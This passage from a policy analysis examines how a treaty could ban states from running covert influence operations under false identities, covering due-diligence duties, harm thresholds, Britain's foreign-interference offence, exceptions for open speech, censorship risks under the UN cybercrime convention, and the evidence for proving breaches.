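The International Court of Justice applied a similar duty in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The court held Albania responsible because the minelaying could not have happened without Albania's knowledge, and Albania had given no warning. The court did not determine who had laid the mines, and Britain did not have to prove that Albania had given any orders.

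For influence operations, such a duty would make norm (c), the voluntary UN norm on the use of a state's territory, binding. A direct ban would not make France responsible for the agency LKM, or Turkey for the company BBS, but both governments could investigate the firms after a complaint. A government that ignored a detailed complaint would also find it harder to claim ignorance later.

The duty works badly when operators spread their work across several countries or hide where they are. It also requires more of some governments than they can or should do. A poor country may have no investigators to spare. The United States might find that its constitution protects an American firm's anonymous political posts, even if the readers are foreign. An authoritarian government could use the duty to justify unmasking its critics. "Reasonable steps" would have to mean steps that respect freedom of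 expression.

A direct ban and a duty to stop operations can work together. In its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica genocide, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the killings to Serbia but found that Serbia had violated its separate duty to prevent genocide. An influence treaty with both obligations would similarly give a victim a legal argument when it could not prove who directed an operation. Russia and China might resist the second obligation because denying that they directed an operation would no longer be enough, and Western governments might resist it because of its effect on private speech.

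### What the state is trying to do

Arms control treaties often cover materials that also have peaceful uses. Chlorine purifies drinking water, and in 1915 the German army used it to kill soldiers at Ypres. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The amount and kind of chemical must also fit that purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 takes the same approach to germs and toxins, so a laboratory may keep a small sample of anthrax to develop a vaccine but not tonnes of it.

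This helps with dual-use tools because language models, translation software and audience research would all remain lawful. The amount also helps in judging whether a government's explanation is plausible. A ministry can explain why its press office has a translation system and twenty named accounts, but it would find it much harder to explain five thousand accounts with invented foreign names, even before any of them had posted.

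A purpose test is less useful for speech than for poison. No state has a legitimate reason to gas a city, but an embassy and a troll farm may both want to persuade voters to oppose a sanctions law. Because their purpose is the same, a treaty can distinguish them only by method. Requiring a more harmful purpose, such as "to destabilise" the other state, would distinguish them in the text, but proving that purpose would require evidence from inside the government, since officials could say that they wanted to inform people and contractors could say that they wanted to be paid.

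Long-term operations make intentions even harder to prove. Hall describes the case of Di Sanh Duong, an Australian who arranged a large donation to a hospital in a minister's constituency, in *The Foreign Hand and Foreign Interference* (2024), a speech he gave as Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. Duong thought the minister might one day become prime minister, and he had communicated covertly with Chinese intelligence officials. An Australian court convicted him of preparing an act of foreign interference, although the minister knew nothing of the plan and any benefit to China might have been a decade away.

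Hall compares such cases with the 1794 treason trial of Thomas Hardy, who had campaigned for equal citizenship. The prosecution argued that equal citizenship would leave no place for a king and that Hardy had therefore imagined the king's death. Hardy's barrister likened this reasoning to a nursery rhyme in which each animal attacks the next. A tribunal would need a similar chain of reasoning to link a few fake accounts to a state's eventual collapse.

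The safest purpose to write into a treaty is therefore a modest one that is evident from the messages themselves, such as "to influence political debate". An accuser could prove it from a hundred posts about the same tax, without knowing what the other government ultimately hoped to gain.

The biological convention also shows the risk of a ban without verification. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, joined it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, using civilian research institutes as cover. The purpose test was sound, but no inspectors had the right to check what the institutes were for.

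### Which part of another country's life to protect

A clause limited to elections would omit the trick on the Peruvian schools, the comments about data centres and the Pentagon's campaign against the Chinese vaccine. It could also miss the preparation for an election, since an operator might spend two years building an audience for a false local news site and begin to discuss candidates only in the last week before the vote. Such a clause would still be the easiest to agree on, because elections have dates, published rules and official results, and few governments would openly claim a right to run fake voters in another country's election.

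"All political processes" would add referendums, legislation, party contests and local planning decisions. It would cover the comments about data centres, because the people who wrote them wanted to change what Americans demanded of politicians. It would still not clearly cover the vaccine campaign, since having an injection is a personal choice. To cover it, drafters could add the use of public services, as British law does. The official notes to that law give the example of a troll farm that turns people against infant vaccines.

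A clause protecting the "overall stability" of a state, the phrase in the agreed UN reports, would protect governments better than their people because it omits operations that keep a government in power. The Russian backers of Radio Lengo Songo, for example, could say that supporting the president made the Central African Republic more stable. The president would be unlikely to complain, although his citizens were hearing a foreign state's script on what sounded like a local station.

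The Council of Europe experts describe the target as the functioning, legitimacy or stability of democratic systems, including public trust in institutions and the media. This is closer to what voters lose when foreigners deceive them, but "legitimacy" and "trust" are as hard to measure as stability, and many states that might join the treaty are not democracies. The phrase "public debate and political decisions in another State" would avoid both problems. It would cover the schools in Peru and the radio station in Bangui, but the treaty would still need the added words on public services to cover the vaccine campaign.

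### Banning conduct or banning results

Drafters can write an influence clause to ban either conduct or results. Under a ban on conduct, using a false identity is a breach whatever its effect, just as a speed limit prohibits driving too fast whether or not anyone gets hurt. A ban on results requires some effect on the target country, like a law against causing death by dangerous driving, which applies only when someone dies.

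The Environmental Modification Convention of 1976 is a useful model for a results threshold because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted it together. It followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon over Vietnam by seeding clouds. Parties promise not to make hostile use of techniques that change the environment if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators recorded that "widespread" meant an area of several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" meant months or about a season, and "severe" meant serious disruption or harm to human life, natural resources or the economy.

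The Environmental Modification Convention covers techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, so meeting one of the three criteria is enough. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions required environmental damage to meet all three of its criteria, "widespread, long-term and severe", and many delegates understood "long-term" to mean decades. An influence treaty that joined its harm criteria with "and" instead of "or" could exclude nearly every known operation.

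For an influence operation, "widespread" could mean a certain number of accounts or people reached, and "long-lasting" could mean months of activity. "Severe" might describe an interrupted vaccination programme. The Breakout Scale could help measure reach, though raters apply it unevenly. But with any threshold, governments also learn how much harm they can do without breaching the treaty. Mexico objected to the environmental convention because it seemed to permit hostile changes to the weather as long as the damage was small.

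A results threshold would also exempt failed campaigns. If an AI company bans an operator's accounts in the first week, the posts may have reached nobody, and the state behind them would not have breached the treaty. The same campaign would be unlawful if it succeeded against a country with weaker defences.

### Why effects are so hard to show

The best-studied case is the Russian operation on Twitter before the 2016 American election. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked survey answers from 1,496 Americans to the posts in their Twitter feeds over the eight months before the vote. They surveyed the same people more than once, so they could check whether opinions changed differently among those with more posts from the operation in their feeds.

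Eady and colleagues estimated that Russian posts could have reached at least 32 million American users. In the last month of the campaign, participants' feeds contained an average of about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Exposure was so concentrated that the typical participant received no Russian posts. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so much of the material reached people who probably already supported Donald Trump. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

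Russia's lawyers could cite this study if a treaty prohibited only operations that changed votes, but it does not prove that the whole Russian effort was harmless. It covered only Twitter and left out both Facebook, where the audience was larger, and the release of stolen Democratic emails. Trump won three decisive states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, and a survey of 1,496 people could easily miss a shift that small. The university centre behind the study says in its summary that the operation "may still have had consequences". So even with unusually good data, a tribunal could not have said whether the operation changed the result.

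Romania's experience is even less conclusive. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had declared no campaign spending, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23 per cent of the vote. Ten days later the president declassified intelligence documents that described a network of some 25,000 TikTok accounts, most of which had become very active two weeks before the vote. The documents compared the methods with Russian ones but gave the public no proof that Russia had run the campaign. The Constitutional Court nevertheless annulled the election on 6 December.

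The court said that undeclared campaign money and the opaque use of digital technology and AI had distorted voters' choice and undermined equality between candidates. It did not need to name a foreign state or estimate how many votes had changed. Soon afterwards the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one of the suspicious TikTok campaigns to money from the National Liberal Party, then in government. The party said it had paid for something else and that others had diverted the campaign. In September 2025 prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order and said Russia had waged a hybrid campaign against Romania. He denies wrongdoing.

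President Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election in May 2025, promised an official report on what had happened. In November 2026 he said that the court had annulled the vote because of undeclared spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). He was responding to a document of more than 400 pages in which the nationalist opposition party AUR makes accusations against the court, the secret services and the European Commission (Rachieru, 2026, *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*). Dan's office replied that the document brought "no new arguments to the legal debate". On the second anniversary of the ruling, the official report had still not appeared (Digi24, 2026, *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport*). *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (Adevărul, 2026) argues that without a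 convincing explanation based on clear evidence, each side has settled on its own explanation.

Romania has shown that someone spent undeclared money on an online campaign that helped Georgescu, but it has not publicly shown how many votes the campaign changed or convinced both camps that the Russian state directed it. The annulment was a severe effect, but Romania's own court caused it. If a treaty counted such a decision as the harm, a government that disliked an election result could create the evidence for its complaint by cancelling the vote.

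A ban on conduct avoids these disputes, but without any threshold, a single fake account run by an embassy intern would violate the treaty. Governments could then draw attention away from serious complaints by filing hundreds of petty ones. Drafters could set a minimum size for the operation, such as a number of false accounts or a period of activity, which can be measured from platform records. They should add up all the accounts run for the same client, or a ministry could stay below the limit by dividing one campaign among ten contractors. Severe effects could still justify a faster response, but a breach would not require them.

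### The British offence as a worked example

Section 13 of Britain's *National Security Act 2023* creates an offence of foreign interference, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Hall's report calls it a "three-legged stool" because prosecutors must prove three things. The accused must have engaged in prohibited conduct, which means a crime, coercion or a misrepresentation. They must have intended an "interference effect" or been reckless about causing one. The conduct must also be linked to a foreign power.

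Suppose a Chinese provincial government pays a company to pose as residents of an English town and object to a new data centre. The false identities are misrepresentations, even if every claim about electricity prices is true. The company wants to affect how councillors use their powers, which is one of the interference effects in the Act. The link to a foreign power exists because regional governments count and the connection may run through a company. If the people who write the comments know who the client is, they commit the offence even if the council approves the data centre. Small changes to the facts produce different answers:

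| Change to the example | Is it still an offence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese embassy posts the same objections under its own name | No | There is no misrepresentation |
| A writer believes the client is an environmental charity | Probably not | The writer must know about the foreign power, or have had good reason to know |
| A volunteer invents the residents without orders, to help China | Yes | Intending to benefit a foreign power is enough |
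| The posts only encourage general distrust of politicians | Probably not | General distrust is not on the list of effects |
| Only one fake resident objects | Yes | The Act sets no minimum size |

The Act focuses mainly on method and intention, so prosecutors don't have to show that anyone changed their mind, and a treaty could do the same. Hall also explains that the volunteer is guilty because foreign powers hide their involvement, and it is often easier to prove whom someone wanted to help than who gave the orders. But relying on whom someone wanted to help works only for punishing individuals. A British court can imprison the volunteer without blaming China, but a treaty tribunal would have to hold China responsible for a stranger's actions.

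The broad link to foreign powers also puts ordinary politics at risk. A person who campaigns for more weapons for Ukraine intends to benefit a foreign government, and if she exaggerates a statistic, she may also have made a misrepresentation. Hall trusts prosecutors not to charge her and juries not to convict her, but he worries that police could still search her home and that newspapers and think tanks will become too cautious. A treaty that required governments to pass similar laws would spread this problem to countries with less independent prosecutors.

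Early experience with the offence provides little guidance on online campaigns. The Crown Prosecution Service reported that in May 2026 a London jury convicted two men of assisting a foreign intelligence service but could not agree on a charge of foreign interference. The Financial Express' *Two men found guilty of spying on Hong Kong dissidents in UK* reports that this charge concerned a forced entry into a woman's home on behalf of the Hong Kong authorities.

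Britain has since found another way to deal with proxies. A 2026 law lets the home secretary list bodies that engage in state threats and makes it an offence to support them. The first three were listed in July, including Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps and a Russian "GRU Volunteer Corps", according to Baker McKenzie's *UK National Security (State Threats) Act 2026*. One government can make such a list quickly, but treaty parties would have to agree on it, and Russia would not vote to name its own proxies.

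The 2023 Act also placed no limits on Britain's own influence operations abroad. "Foreign power" does not include the British government, and the interference effects concern British institutions, British interests and people's rights in Britain, so the offence would not cover a British agency that ran fake accounts in Moscow. If British negotiators offered section 13 as a model, their Russian counterparts could accept most of the wording and ask that it also cover Britain's own conduct.

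## Write the exceptions for lawful speech, diplomacy and war

Before signing a treaty, a government will check what it could still do. Well-drafted exceptions could protect battlefield deception for NATO members, state media for China and private speech for countries with a free press, without weakening the ban on addressing another state's public under a false identity.

Some lawful conduct needs no exception because the ban doesn't cover it. An ambassador who lobbies a minister in private is not addressing the public, and neither is an army that misleads an enemy commander. Governments will still want the treaty to list the most important cases, because they don't trust one another to read the ban narrowly.

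### Open influence and small print

*Nothing in this treaty's rule on false identities prohibits a State from addressing the public of another State if the message itself makes clear, in a language its audience understands, which State is responsible for it.*

This exception would protect an ambassador's newspaper article, a registered lobbyist's advertisement and a labelled state channel, even one with an AI newsreader. It applies only to the false-identity rule, so a labelled channel still could not broadcast the wrong polling date. The wording avoids giving states a right to address foreign publics, because the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations bars diplomats from interfering in their host's internal affairs and host governments would want to keep that rule.

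The difficult part is deciding how visible the state's name has to be. In 2022 Al-Mashareq, an Arabic news site, disclosed on its “About” page that US Central Command sponsored it. A careful reader could find this out, but someone who saw a single article on a phone probably would not.

| Where the sponsor's name appears | What most people see | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| In a company register | A news site with no stated owner | No |
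| On an “About” page | An article that looks independent once somebody shares it | No |
| On an account's profile | Unlabelled posts in a feed | Only if the platform shows the label beside each post |
| On every item, but as a company or foundation | A name that means nothing to them | No, unless the item also names the state |
| On every item, naming the state | The sponsor together with the message | Yes |

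Britain has a similar rule for domestic politics. A 2022 law, described in the European Court of Human Rights' *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), requires online campaign material to display the name and address of its promoter and of anyone on whose behalf the promoter publishes it. A treaty could require the same of states.

Labels get lost when people copy a text or a chatbot summarises it. A state should not be responsible when other people drop its label, unless it pays them to. The covert pro-Western network that researchers exposed in 2022 used fake accounts to share articles from websites that disclosed their American military sponsor. Those disclosures would not excuse the use of fake accounts.

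Cultural exchange is harder to label because it consists of relationships rather than messages. The Council of Europe experts warn that governments can covertly use diaspora groups, youth networks and educational programmes for interference. A scholarship offered in a ministry's name would clearly be lawful. A youth group that campaigns on a foreign ministry's instructions while presenting itself as independent would not qualify for the exception, even if its members agreed with the campaign.

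### Private speech

*This treaty places no duties on private persons. No State may rely on it to restrict expression or association, or presume that people act for another State because of their opinions, foreign contacts or foreign funding.*

The exception for lawful speech is for journalists who agree with a foreign government, exiles who write under false names and charities that depend on foreign grants. International law already protects all three to some extent. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) gives everyone the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict that freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.

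Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the same freedom across frontiers and permits restrictions for a longer list of aims. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a restriction has a clear basis in law, is necessary in a democratic society and is proportionate to its aim.

A ministry that runs fake accounts cannot claim these rights for itself, but its audience has a right to receive information. A rule against false identities barely interferes with that right, because the ministry can send the same message under its own name.

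Russia's Foreign Agents Act of 2012 shows the harm a vague law on foreign influence can do. It required Russian organisations to register as "foreign agents" if they received foreign funding and engaged in political activity. In *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (June 2022), the European Court of Human Rights decided 61 applications against the Act and found the terms "foreign funding" and "political activity" too unpredictable. Officials had treated cleaning river banks and distributing free condoms as political activity. One group was deemed to have foreign funding because a hotel in Oslo had refunded an overpayment. When the election monitor Golos turned down prize money from Norway, a Russian court at one stage held that refusing the money showed "the authority of an owner" over it.

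The Act had exceptions for culture, health care, charity and the protection of nature, but they gave little protection. An environmental group lost its exception as soon as it commented on an official decision about the environment. Treaty drafters should expect the same result from any exception that a government can interpret for itself.

The court also objected that the Act presumed foreign control from foreign money and let nobody rebut the presumption. One group was labelled a foreign agent after the French embassy paid for a seminar on the safety of human-rights defenders. The label also led homeless people to turn down shelter from one charity because they did not want help from “foreign agents”.

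The draft treaty has a similar weakness, because "political debate" is no more precise than "political activity". The vagueness is less harmful in a rule that also requires a false identity and a state that ordered or paid for the operation. But a national law that used the phrase to decide which citizens to investigate would recreate the Russian problem. The exception therefore forbids governments to presume that a funder controls the people it funds.

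Russia later extended foreign agent status to media organisations and then to individual journalists, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). In *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that the expanded law also violated freedom of expression and association. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, and the European Convention on Human Rights had stopped binding it in September 2022. A treaty that only referred to the court's standards would therefore mean little to Russia, or to China, which was never a party to the Convention, so drafters would do better to write the court's tests into the treaty itself.

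### When a state has to protect its elections

Governments can also fail voters by doing too little. In the Bradshaw case, members of the British parliament complained that Britain had not properly investigated Russian interference or built an adequate legal defence against it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the right to free elections may require a state to act if a hostile power creates a real risk of impairing the "very essence" of that right. *Disinformation, foreign interference and the right to free elections before the ECtHR*, a journal article on the case, describes this as the first time the court had recognised that foreign information manipulation engages the right.

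Britain still won unanimously. The court found shortcomings in the government's first response, but noted two parliamentary inquiries and three later Acts. It refused to create a separate duty to investigate, although a flagrant failure to look into credible allegations could count against a state. It also left governments a wide choice of methods, partly because they disagree on what works and partly because of the "very fine line" between countering disinformation and censorship. The court later refused to send the case to its Grand Chamber (De Naeyer, 2026, *The Bradshaw Show*), so the judgment stands.

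Bradshaw and Ecodefence are compatible. Even in Ecodefence, the court said that foreign involvement in elections or party funding might justify stricter rules, but it requires evidence. The Council of Europe study describes a 2020 case in which Moldova had disqualified a party for allegedly using foreign or undeclared money. The court found a violation because the authorities had not based the decision on sufficient evidence.

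A clause allowing states to take measures to protect their elections would be unwise, because governments that censor their opponents already call this protection. Human-rights law can continue to govern a state's duties to its own voters, such as those Britain owed in Bradshaw. The treaty is needed to govern a state's duties to voters in other countries.

### Broadcasts and tools for censored audiences

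*Nothing in this treaty prohibits a State from openly providing people in another State with news, or with tools for reading and communicating privately. This treaty does not determine whether a State may block them.*

Western governments have long broadcast to countries that censor their own media, and the United States has helped pay for tools such as Tor and Psiphon, which let users get around blocks. They argue that if people have a right to seek information regardless of frontiers, a foreign government that helps them do so is supporting a right that their own government denies. People are also free to choose whether to open Tor or tune in to the BBC.

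China and Russia start from the state's authority over its territory. *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), published by FDD, a Washington institute that is very critical of both governments, describes their idea of digital sovereignty as a government's right to control the internet its citizens use. On this view, a foreign power that pays for circumvention tools is organising people to break local law. Russia also suspects the motives of states that invoke rights. During the UN cybercrime negotiations, a Russian official told the state news agency TASS that some opponents wanted “to preserve their domination in the information space” through technology that could control other countries.

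This view has more legal support than Western governments usually admit. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, lets members cut off private communications that break their laws or appear dangerous to state security. In 1982 the General Assembly adopted principles under which a state should reach agreement with a country before starting to broadcast satellite television to it. The vote was 107 to 13, and many of the opponents were Western states. But neither text overrides Article 19, and a general power to block does not make every block necessary.

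The EU also banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022, and an EU court upheld the ban on RT's French channel that July. The EU banned them for supporting the invasion of Ukraine, not for hiding who owned them. A Russian negotiator could point out that Europeans needed circumvention tools to watch RT after the ban.

Neither side is likely to persuade the other, so the draft exception leaves blocking to other law. The United States could keep funding Tor, and China could keep blocking it. Human-rights groups would dislike this, but China and Russia would not join a treaty that forbade blocking, and most democracies would not join one that authorised it.

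The word "openly" would still exclude covertly financed news, such as Radio Free Europe's broadcasts when the CIA secretly funded it. A privacy tool with a hidden sponsor would not normally breach the false-identity rule, because it carries other people's messages. It could breach the rule if the sponsor used it to show political messages from an invented organisation.

### Deception in war

*In an armed conflict, this treaty does not prohibit a party from deceiving an opposing party's armed forces in ways that the law of armed conflict allows.*

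The law of war has allowed ruses for centuries. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Armies may also drop leaflets, broadcast to enemy soldiers and urge them to surrender. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military manuals accept the same basic distinction between ruses and treachery. The law prohibits several kinds of deception and psychological pressure:

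- Perfidy: a fighter may not kill or wound enemies by first making them believe that the law protects them or obliges them to protect him, for example by pretending to surrender.
- Protected symbols: nobody may misuse the red cross or use the UN emblem without permission.
- Terror: a party may not make threats of violence whose primary purpose is to terrorise civilians.
- Prisoners: a captor must protect them from insults and public curiosity, so it could not publish humiliating videos of them, whether real or doctored.
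- Occupied territory: an occupying power may not use propaganda to get local people to enlist in its forces.

A state can also break the law by encouraging others to commit abuses. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had done this by giving the contras in Nicaragua a manual on psychological operations.

Generative AI makes some ruses more convincing but does not change these limits. A fake video in which a general orders his troops to lay down their arms is probably lawful, like a false order over the radio. Faking the announcement of a ceasefire is unlawful. The US Army's 1956 field manual called it treacherous to broadcast falsely that the two sides had agreed to an armistice. The ban on terror would also prohibit using a voice clone of a mayor to threaten to bomb a city in order to cause panic.

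The law is less clear about a forged evacuation notice that doesn't threaten civilians but sends them down a dangerous road. A treaty could add a short rule against deceiving civilians about evacuation, shelter or medical care, and few armies would openly oppose it.

Some governments would want the exception to cover enemy civilians as well, since the law of war does not generally forbid misleading propaganda aimed at them. Armies also cannot always reach enemy soldiers without reaching civilians. From 1943 Britain ran Soldatensender Calais, a radio station disguised as a German military one, and German civilians listened too. The exception should allow such spillover. But if it covered operations aimed mainly at civilians, voters in countries at war could lose the treaty's protection for years.

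A state might also try to use the exception for war to cover operations against countries outside the conflict. Russia could claim that fake German voters who oppose arms for Ukraine are part of its military campaign, and Russian officials have said that NATO is in effect fighting Russia. The words “opposing party” would exclude Germany unless it was actually a party to the conflict, which depends on the facts of the fighting and not on what either government declares. The Council of Europe study notes that the EU likewise separates information manipulation from military operations under the law of war.

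### The fear that a treaty would license censorship

Many human-rights lawyers would object to any such treaty, whatever its exceptions, because they would expect some governments to use it against their critics. They have good reason to worry. Russia promoted the UN Convention against Cybercrime, and FDD reports that Russia and China wanted it to cover content such as disinformation, extremism and subversion.

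The treaty text that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 does not make extremism an offence. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) lists the offences it does include, which are mainly attacks on computers and data, along with online fraud, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The Russian Federation (2024) complained that the draft had left out its articles on terrorist and extremist crimes. Russia now plans to ratify the treaty with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

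Negotiators also disagreed over a safeguard in Article 6, which begins “Nothing in this Convention shall be interpreted as permitting suppression of human rights”. GI-TOC (2024), a research group on organised crime, reports that China, Russia and India were among the states that supported Iran's objection to explicit human-rights references in January 2024. Egypt and more than 35 other states later wanted to delete the list of protected rights, according to Digital Watch. Iran then forced a vote on removing the safeguard and lost 102 to 23, with 26 abstentions. Russia and India were among the 23, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Adopts Controversial Cybercrime Treaty*.

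According to Digital Watch, Russia's delegate argued that the safeguard's supporters mainly wanted an excuse to refuse cooperation. He was partly right about the effect of such safeguards, since another article lets a state refuse legal help if it has substantial grounds to believe that a request aims to punish someone for their political opinions. A dissident's lawyers would say that the article is meant to allow such refusals.

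The vote shows that a large majority will defend a rights clause, but the convention can still be abused. States can ask one another for electronic evidence of any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years. FDD points out that Russian law allows sentences of up to 15 years for criticising the war in Ukraine.

Russia has also returned to the crimes it failed to include. CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*, from a project that supports civil-society groups in digital policy, reports that it has proposed a supplementary protocol covering extremism and crimes involving AI. The United States questions whether a protocol is needed before anyone has tested the convention, and Brazil wants to leave out offences that lack broad agreement. A UN meeting in January 2027 will take up the question, which Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could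 Get Worse*, calls another opening for Russia's information-control agenda. Civil-society groups may have little say in how states apply the convention, because governments have not agreed on the terms of their participation, write Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

### Can a treaty bind only states?

Supporters of an influence treaty can reply that the cybercrime convention is about punishing people, while theirs would restrain governments. If the treaty creates no crimes and no duty to remove posts, it gives censors no new legal power. This is a strong reply, but it depends on drafters leaving out both provisions.

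An influence treaty would have to leave out a clause that is standard in arms control, the requirement that each party make the treaty's prohibitions criminal law at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a clause. If an influence treaty included one, the cybercrime convention could extend the damage. CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime* reproduces Article 4 of that convention, which requires parties to ensure that offences established under other UN treaties they have joined are also crimes when committed online. Article 4 would not apply to an influence treaty that established no offences.

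Governments could still use the treaty to justify censorship. In Ecodefence, Russia defended its foreign-agent law by comparing it to the American Foreign Agents Registration Act, although the American law requires evidence that a person acts for a foreign principal. A future government could cite an influence treaty just as loosely. The exception for private speech would give judges and critics clear grounds to reject that argument, but only if its terms are precise. FDD criticises Article 6 of the cybercrime convention for referring to “applicable” human-rights law, which lets each state decide what applies. Repeating the tests from Article 19 of the ICCPR would give states less discretion.

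The proposed duty to stop influence operations at home would affect private speakers, even though the obligation falls on states. A government cannot stop a private firm's campaign without acting against the firm, and it may first have to unmask the people behind the accounts.

Drafters could limit the duty to operations with specific evidence that a foreign state ordered or paid for them, and require an independent court to approve any step against a private person. The French agency LKM would then fall outside the duty, because nobody has shown that a government directed its fake news sites. The court requirement would offer little protection in countries where judges follow the government's wishes. If negotiators cannot agree on both limits, they should drop the duty and keep the ban on states' own operations.

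## Work out how a breach could be detected and proved

A treaty that bans states from addressing foreign publics under false identities needs a way to detect violations. Paul Nitze, a senior American arms-control adviser, gave the best-known standard for verification in 1988, when the Senate was considering the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit of it. Under UN principles from the same year, the evidence should also be clear and convincing.

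For influence operations, a significant breach could mean one above the treaty's minimum size. Detecting it in time will often mean detecting it before a vote. Most of the suspicious TikTok accounts in Romania became very active only two weeks before the first round of voting, so a six-month inquiry would have ended far too late. The evidence also has to convince governments that trust neither side.

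Under the missile treaty, each side declared its missiles, and inspectors counted them, saw them destroyed and kept watch outside a factory that had made them. This worked because missiles are large, few factories can make them, and after the deadline having even one was a violation. An influence operation gives inspectors no comparable object to look for, because an ordinary press office can lawfully own all the same tools.

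The equipment is also too small to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to verify limits on AI hardware, concludes that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster of 100 such chips fits inside a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary-looking air conditioning.

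An influence operation can run on far less computing power. The American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future reports in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the Russian network CopyCop probably writes articles with models of 8 billion parameters. Models of that size run on a good gaming computer. At 30 words a second, one computer could write more than 80,000 thirty-word posts a day.

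### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can prove | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' logs | The companies | Use of AI, invented personas, purpose | Who employed the user, and what happened next |
| Platform account data | Social media companies | False identity, number of accounts, coordination | Who ordered the campaign |
| Domain and hosting records | Registrars and hosting firms; partly public | That several websites have one operator | Whether the operator works for a state |
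| Payments | Banks and advertising platforms | Who paid | What the client asked for |
| Leaked documents | Journalists and researchers | Orders, budgets, purpose | Whether the papers are genuine and the plan went ahead |
| Intelligence | Governments | The state's role | How the accuser knows |
| Watermarks and provenance records | AI, camera and software companies | Which model or device made a file | Who published it, and why |
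| Detectors of AI text | Anyone who buys or builds one | Probable use of AI | Identity, purpose and the state's role |

An AI company's logs are unusually good evidence of purpose because operators tell the model what they want. In one of the Chinese cases of June 2026, OpenAI found a work report about Facebook that recommended trustworthy "daily life" personas, backup accounts and precautions to keep the platform from noticing coordination. In the other, a user told ChatGPT to write content that would benefit China. Few tribunals would need more evidence of concealment or purpose, but neither log named the institution that gave the orders.

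An AI company's logs also don't show what a user does with other companies' tools. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the user's later reports suggested to OpenAI that Chinese law enforcement had launched it without the company's model. Axios describes a Russian operator who used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for another company's video model.

Disclosure is also voluntary. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that companies will stop sharing their findings unless governments encourage or require it (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). A treaty could oblige its parties to make AI companies keep logs for a fixed period. That would preserve evidence, but it would also leave large stores of private conversations that governments could obtain.

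Social media companies hold the best evidence of a false identity: sign-up details, devices, login times and advertising payments. If forty accounts claiming to belong to mothers in Ohio post from the same two phones during office hours in Beijing, investigators hardly need to know which model wrote the comments. Outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence. OpenAI connected two groups of X accounts partly because both quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours and because the accounts were new and had few followers. Location data can mislead because VPNs hide foreign operators and make honest users in censored countries look foreign.

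Outsiders can check many website records. Recorded Future found 35 fake American news sites whose addresses the CopyCop network had registered on a single day in January 2025. The sites almost certainly shared a server. Another CopyCop address led to a server in Russia that also hosted personal projects of John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. By September, only six of the 35 sites had carried the network's own stories or appeared on social media, while the rest republished rewritten news. Investigators can therefore sometimes find fake outlets before the operators make much use of them.

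But a shared server does not show who gives the orders. Recorded Future at first judged only that CopyCop was "likely aligned with the Russian government", based on hosting, security certificates and similar evidence, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. Stronger evidence came later from documents and payments. In October 2024 The Washington Post reported on Russian documents obtained by a European intelligence service, and the US Treasury announced sanctions that December. Recorded Future credits the Post and the Treasury with establishing links between Dougan, a Moscow institute and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the network's own AI servers.

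Payments are less useful as evidence when operators are careful. Some buyers of Russian political advertisements on Facebook in 2016 paid in roubles, but few would repeat that mistake. A firm with several clients can also pay its staff and suppliers from one account, so investigators may need a contract or invoice to connect a campaign to a ministry.

Leaked documents can supply that connection, but they appear by luck and often years late. The accused state will probably call them forgeries, and that defence is more plausible now that a language model can write a convincing ministry memo. Treaty investigators could ask that a leaked document match a record the leaker could not have altered, such as a platform's log of when an account first appeared.

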